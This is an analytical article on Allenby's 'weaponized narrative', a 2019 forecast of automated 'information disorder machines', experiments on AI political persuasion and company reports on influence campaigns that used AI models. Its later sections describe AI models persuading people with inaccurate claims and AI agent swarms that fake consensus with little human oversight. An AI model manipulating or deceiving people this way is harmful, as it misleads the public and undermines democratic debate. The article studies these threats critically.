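Scholars disagree about whether social media isolates people from opposing views. Allenby wrote that it sorts people into "like-minded bubbles," but Nyhan reports that most people do not live in one. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a review in which only five of 55 studies found no evidence of such bubbles, and all five relied on people's descriptions of their own habits. However, 44 of the 55 studies drew on a single platform, and someone who hears only one side on Twitter may hear the other on television or at work.

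### The Enlightenment and the United States

The Enlightenment was the European movement of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that placed reason and observation above religious and traditional authority. Allenby called the United States "the world's leading Enlightenment power" because its founders had learned from Locke, Voltaire and Montesquieu and designed a government for informed citizens. Such a government loses its justification if citizens stop reasoning from facts, so it has much more to lose than a regime that never relied on their reasoning.

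The argument also has a practical side. American law separates civilian from military functions, and public from private ones. An attack that uses stolen data, a private platform and a foreign broadcaster crosses all of these lines, and no single agency is responsible for stopping it. This is probably the strongest part of the case, because a government could try to fix this particular weakness.

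The claim that America is *uniquely* exposed has less support. Allenby did not compare countries, and France also has strong Enlightenment roots. The clearest Russian success in the white paper is Ukraine, which he explained by the country's existing division between east and west, not by its philosophy. If people usually accept factual corrections that go against their politics, as Wood and Porter found, then individual judgment is sounder than Allenby feared.

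### Allenby's concessions

Allenby raised several objections himself. He acknowledged that information warfare is old, citing British posters from the First World War about "Huns Bayoneting Belgian Babies." He thought it "highly doubtful" that American divisions were worse than ever, given the years before the Civil War, the populist revolts of the nineteenth century and the conflicts over Vietnam and race. He also conceded that troll factories mostly exploit existing tensions.

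These concessions change the argument, because if the divisions are domestic and the country has survived worse, a foreign campaign aggravates an existing problem and is not the main threat. Allenby came close to this position in the essay, where he called weaponized narrative "simply one indicator" that the West's assumptions and institutions were becoming obsolete. The concessions do not undermine the narrower claim that a hostile state can aggravate real grievances at little cost, and that a country makes this easier by neglecting them. To show that such campaigns threatened the survival of the Western order, Allenby needed evidence that the aggravation was large, and he had none.

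### Remedies

In the short term, Allenby wanted institutions that could respond quickly to cyberattacks and false stories, and a way to deter attackers. He doubted that the United States could deter them by responding in kind. Russians were already used to "alternate facts," he wrote, so leaking details of their leaders' secret deals would achieve little, and joining in would spread the cynicism that Russia relied on. This was a retreat from the January article, which had called for using weaponized narrative.

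He suggested striking at other weak points instead. The United States could threaten to subsidize fracking, which would lower world oil prices and hurt a Russian state that depended on oil and gas. It could also support the satirical comics about Putin. But cheap oil would also hurt friendly exporters such as Norway and Canada, and comics sold in Eastern Europe and the Balkans might never reach the Russians whose respect Putin needs. As a less provocative option, *Launching Narrative into the Information Battlefield* proposes that democratic armed forces, which cannot properly use deception, tell true, well-made stories about their operations almost as they happen.

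For the medium term, Allenby recommended reducing the economic, racial and religious tensions that troll farms exploit, and supporting mainstream news media. He admitted that the media might have less influence than during the Cold War, since many people now get their news from social media. Nyhan's evidence suggests also discouraging politicians from repeating false claims and tying them to party or group identity.

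For the long term, Allenby wanted scholars to develop a theory of weaponized narrative, as they had slowly done for nuclear weapons, and Americans to revive the story of their country as a "Shining City on the Hill." In the essay, he looked to states, cities and private firms to revive that story because he considered national politics too degraded. Small Wars Journal carries a similar argument that American society resists control from the top. But Allenby also predicted many competing stories at every level, and he did not explain how one unifying national story could emerge from them.

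### American counter-influence offices since 2025

Allenby's short-term remedy depends on government offices that watch for foreign campaigns, and in 2025 the Trump administration closed or cut back several of them. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force to free resources and end the risk of "further weaponization." In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, saying it had cost more than $50 million a year and had censored Americans. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant and announced that it would no longer be a separate office. Critics replied that the offices tracked foreign governments, not American opinion, and that closing them left the country more vulnerable to Russia, China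 and Iran.

The government still has some interest in influence. *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) cites a section of the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 defense bill titled "Narrative Intelligence and Cognitive Warfare." Maan, who now runs ASU's narrative project, has written about a new Director of Cognitive Advantage, whose job is to win "the battle for influence, perception, and decision-making." Maan advised the new director to begin by studying the cultural stories of America's adversaries.

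## The forecast of automated influence campaigns

In May 2019 the Weaponized Narrative Initiative hosted a two-day workshop in Tempe, Arizona, on how weaponized narrative might develop over the next ten years. ASU's Threatcasting Lab ran the workshop, and its director, the futurist Brian David Johnson, wrote the report. He forecast automated systems that would manipulate people individually and on a mass scale, and so endanger the United States.

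Experiments and threat reports from 2025 and 2026 support parts of the forecast. AI can change political opinions in conversation, but personal data makes it only slightly more persuasive. Most of the AI-assisted campaigns that companies have exposed reached few real people.

### How the workshop worked

The Threatcasting Lab counted over 40 participants, while ASU News' *Fighting the threats of the future now* put the number at about 50. They came from universities, companies, government and the military, and included Allenby, Garreau and members of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. The institute sponsored the lab's report, according to West Point's library record.

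Threatcasting has four phases:

1. Experts brief the participants, who then split into groups of three or four. Each group picks out the main points of one briefing and writes down what each point implies for the future and what someone should do about it.
2. Each group rolls 20-sided dice to choose one point from every briefing. From these points it builds a story about one person in one place who faces a threat, in this case in 2028 or 2029. The group then looks at the event from the attacker's side and asks what technology, support and training the attacker would need.
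3. The group works back from the story to the present. It looks for "gates," which are steps that defenders can take, and "flags," which are warning events that defenders cannot control. It also plans what to do in the next four years and in the four after that.
4. The organizers compare the stories, look for patterns and write recommendations.

The groups use dice because people who choose freely tend to pick points that fit the future they already expect. The 2019 briefings came from Benjamin Decker, who investigates online disinformation; Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, together with David Bray; and Bradley Snyder, who spoke about people born after the mid-1990s. The groups produced 24 stories.

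This kind of exercise can show how an attack might work and which weaknesses it would exploit, but not how likely it is, because nobody assigns probabilities and the dice produce varied scenarios rather than likely ones. The lab reported that the machines exploited people's fears and prejudices in every story, but this agreement is weak evidence because all the groups had heard the same three briefings at a workshop about weaponized narrative.

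Johnson told ASU News, "We don't want to make predictions," but the report's summary states that new technologies "will enable" adversaries to mechanize information disorder. Someone who reads only the summary could mistake the report's imagined cases for predictions.

### The information disorder machine

"Information disorder" is a term from a 2017 Council of Europe report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. It covers false information shared without intending harm, false information shared to cause harm, and genuine information, such as private emails, released to cause harm. An information disorder machine is an automated system for producing and spreading such material. Its operator aims it at a group, a place or an organization, and it tailors its messages to each person in that target, adjusting them as the person's habits, opinions and actions change.

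The lab's central claim was that this real-time microtargeting, which uses data about individuals to tailor what each one sees, could have "macro effects" on a whole society. It expected that likely advances in AI would let machines tailor messages to millions of people. It had much less support for the idea that these messages would together affect the whole country. Besides the stories, it cited a 2018 study of at least 29 Russian accounts that had joined both sides of the Black Lives Matter debate on Twitter. The passages it quoted show that the accounts were active, but not that they changed anyone's mind.

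Much of the idea came from Matt Chessen, a US diplomat and State Department technology adviser who also attended the workshop. *The MADCOM future* (Chessen, 2017), a paper for the Atlantic Council, used "MADCOMs" for machine-driven communications tools that use AI for computational propaganda. Chessen expected that machines with enough data from social media, browsing and grocery shopping would identify people's wants and fears better than the people themselves could. The machines could then persuade, distract or intimidate each person differently. Chessen expected this "over the next few years," while the lab looked a decade ahead.

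The lab developed the concept for the Army in a 2020 sequel, *Information Warfare and the Future of Conflict* (Johnson, Draudt and colleagues), which drew on the 2019 workshop and two later ones. In its opening story, fake videos of UN troops destroying holy sites in North Africa draw an armed mob to a base, and a rocket kills three soldiers. The sequel repeats the definition of the machine almost word for word and adds no measurements of the machine's effects.

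### "There will be Blood"

The first story in the 2019 report takes place at a polling station in San Antonio, Texas, in November 2028. Tammy has seen a video in which socialists deputize illegal immigrants and use confiscated guns to "protect" the polls, and she brings her AR-15 rifle. Diego has seen a video of far-right militias beating women of color and handing them to immigration officers, and he brings a bat. The crowds start pushing, a man with a bat rushes at Tammy, and she shoots Diego in the chest. Three months later, both videos turn out to be fakes that foreign state-backed accounts had spread on both sides, but by then nobody believes it or cares.

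The basic method is realistic, since Russian operators had already used it in Houston. But that also makes the story a poor illustration of the machine, because two videos, one for each political camp, would be enough, and the attacker would not need to know anything about Tammy or Diego personally. The violence also depends on things the videos don't provide, including the rifle and each side's existing belief that the other would steal an election.

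The ending is probably too pessimistic about corrections, which people usually accept when they see them. It is more convincing about timing, since a correction that arrives three months after a shooting cannot prevent the shooting.

### Users, warning signs and countermeasures

Allenby had excluded most domestic politics from the definition of weaponized narrative, but in the workshop groups' stories, corporations, political parties and special interest groups also used the machines, often legally. In "A Family Affair," a corporation that fronts for a foreign state wants an Iowa family's farm and its soybean-growing data. It manipulates the husband's social media feeds, connects him with another woman and turns the local church against his wife.

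The lab conceded that it had no word for all these users, because "adversary" hardly describes a lawful business or party. It also said that any defense against the machines would affect businesses and hostile states equally. That is a serious problem in the United States, where the Constitution limits what the government can do about domestic speech.

The report's main warning signs were these:

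- AI that tailors media to one person's data and adapts as the data change, and advertising systems that generate personal ads in real time
- Social media platforms and algorithms that no outsider can audit
- Falling trust in the federal government and in established sources of knowledge, and acceptance of deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) as normal
- Pandemics, natural disasters and economic crises, which give attackers an opening
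- Hostile states that work with the far right and far left at once, or that target members of one family in different ways

Several of these are too general to be useful. Disasters happen and trust falls without any machine, and platforms were already opaque in 2019.

The proposed actions include tools to detect and attribute attacks, support for watchdog groups, teams that expose fakes during disasters, reviews of foreign purchases of American companies, and a military draft. The lab did not rank the actions or estimate what they would cost, so a government could not easily choose among them.

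"Weaponize authenticity" meant using truth to counter the machines. The idea comes partly from "The Authenticity Revolution," a story set in China, in which a woman named Zhang goes offline for a weekend and accidentally starts a movement. Young people stop wearing sensors, write by hand and take the stairs to avoid the elevator's technology. The report's appendix gives the movement the slogan "Never trust a truth you can't touch." This defense is risky because someone who followed it would reject true reports of a distant war along with the fakes, and general distrust is one of the things an attacker wants.

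### Can AI change political views?

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

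Conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4o, the model that the researchers followed up, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of conversation remained a month later.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI increased giving by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

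AI's advantage came from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it.

This kind of persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

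These results fit poorly with Allenby's view that stories overpower facts. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction to give facts and evidence worked better than all seven alternatives, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. In 2026, human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on information. However, the experiments tested opinions on policy, and a story that gives someone an identity may work differently.

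Claims do not have to be true to persuade. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive combinations of model and method made inaccurate claims 30 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent on average. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of persuasion. In the 2026 study, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

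Chessen and the lab were right that AI would become very persuasive, but the experiments don't confirm their full forecast. The participants were paid volunteers, and agreeing more with a policy is very different from distrusting an election or carrying out an armed attack on one.

### Does personalization add much?

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested microtargeting in 2025. In the simplest version, they told the model the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In more elaborate versions, they trained models on those answers plus nine personal details such as age, gender and party, or used the same data to pick the reply most likely to persuade that individual. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point, while instructing the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3.

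This is the strongest evidence against the lab's central claim that the machine's power comes from personal data. If a general argument works nearly as well as a tailored one, an attacker gains little from building a psychological profile of every citizen.

Microtargeting may still matter for two reasons. Even without a profile, a chatbot responds to what a person writes, so the effect of an ordinary conversation already includes some real-time adaptation. The experiments also assigned people to conversations, while a real attacker can use data to choose whom to approach. Finding the few people already angry enough to act, or frightened enough to keep silent, could matter more than tailoring the message to them.

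### AI-run campaigns and their reach

States already use AI to produce propaganda. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had adopted AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the site was DCWeekly.org, and the researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change. Output doubled and the articles stayed as persuasive as before, though doubling output does not by itself double the number of readers.

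AI companies have published the most detailed evidence on how far influence campaigns reach. They rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One, the lowest, covers activity that stays in one community on one platform. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns from China, one blaming AI data centers for higher electricity bills and the other attacking US tariffs. OpenAI put the activity in Category One because most posts drew little or no response.

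In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank with its own index of national "sovereignty." Its posts typically got few views, but related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, which put the campaign at the low end of Category Three. Much of the deception did not involve AI. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked on the think tank's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere.

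Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations using its model Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Of the eight it rated, four were in Category One or Two and three in Category Three. The highest rating, Category Four, went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast daily on an FM radio station. In general, the widest real audiences came through state media, a much older technology than the lab had in mind.

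Three of the nine operations each resemble part of an information disorder machine:

- **Malaysia.** An Istanbul company sold a platform with about 1,000 fake accounts. It used census data and millions of voter records to aim at divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It targeted districts, however, and Anthropic found no evidence that it broke through to real communities.
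- **Iran.** People linked to an exiled opposition group had Claude imitate a real activist, after reading about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, and hold live conversations with his contacts. They also built psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. This was true individual targeting, but on a small scale and with human managers approving the content.
- **Bangladesh.** One man or woman with a script produced at least 300 false stories in support of a party that had lost power. The process needed little supervision, but it turned out fixed batches for a general rural audience.

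None of the nine operations had the combination of individual targeting, a high degree of automation and a mass audience that the lab had forecast. Human labor is still important even in the best-funded campaigns. After OpenAI exposed a Chinese effort to discredit Japan's prime minister, the company's investigator Ben Nimmo called such operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained," according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

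The low ratings may understate the danger, because the companies stopped some campaigns before they could grow. The companies also see only the activity on their own models. OpenAI reported that China's strategy favors Chinese models that operators can run on their own computers, where American companies cannot monitor them.

A campaign's effect depends as much on how many people it reaches as on how far it persuades them. If one percent of a population had a conversation that moved each participant by 10 points, average opinion would move by only 0.1 point. The conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people are likely to spend that long on a stranger's political argument unless someone pays them.

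A campaign can also influence many people by faking a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate toward shared goals, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and work across platforms. Such a swarm is similar to the lab's machine, but it relies less on finding the perfect message for each person. Many apparently independent voices create the impression that most people agree, and real people adjust their views to match.

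The mechanism is plausible, and the personalization results are not evidence against it, but Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional. Their examples of AI in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States are deepfakes and fabricated news outlets, which are much simpler than a swarm.

### Which warning signs have appeared

The technical signs have largely appeared. AI can now tailor a message to one person and revise it during a conversation, and the Iranian case is an example of its use on real targets. Anthropic also found a Chinese operation that used Claude to identify people it could pressure through their relatives in Xinjiang. That resembles the lab's warning about family members, although the purpose was to recruit informants rather than influence the public.

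The lab was most clearly right about who would use these tools. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and changed political sides, apparently to suit its clients. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, much as the attackers in "There will be Blood" do. In Kenya, someone used one set of instructions to write both fake grassroots posts supporting the government and promotions for shops. An investigator quoted in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) said AI has lowered costs enough for many more firms to sell such services.

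Some domestic users are open about using AI. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study unrelated to the work by Wack and colleagues, found that Indian influencers, political consultants and advertisers often made their use of it obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble, and that they wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them. The lab's category of "non-traditional adversaries" is therefore too broad if it treats an open campaign advertisement and a secret network of fake accounts as the same threat.

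The social signs are harder to judge. The lab had listed pandemics as an opportunity for attackers, so the pandemic that began within a year of the workshop does not by itself confirm anything about the machines. Schroeder and colleagues describe a sharp decline in trust in media, science and government. They also see people becoming more skeptical of unverified content, which is the opposite of accepting deepfakes as normal.

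The largest predicted effects have not appeared. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI traced any political violence to the influence campaigns described in these reports. In another of the workshop's stories, Texas is close to leaving the union, but no state is close to doing so today. The lab's ten-year forecast runs until 2029, so these effects could still appear within that period.
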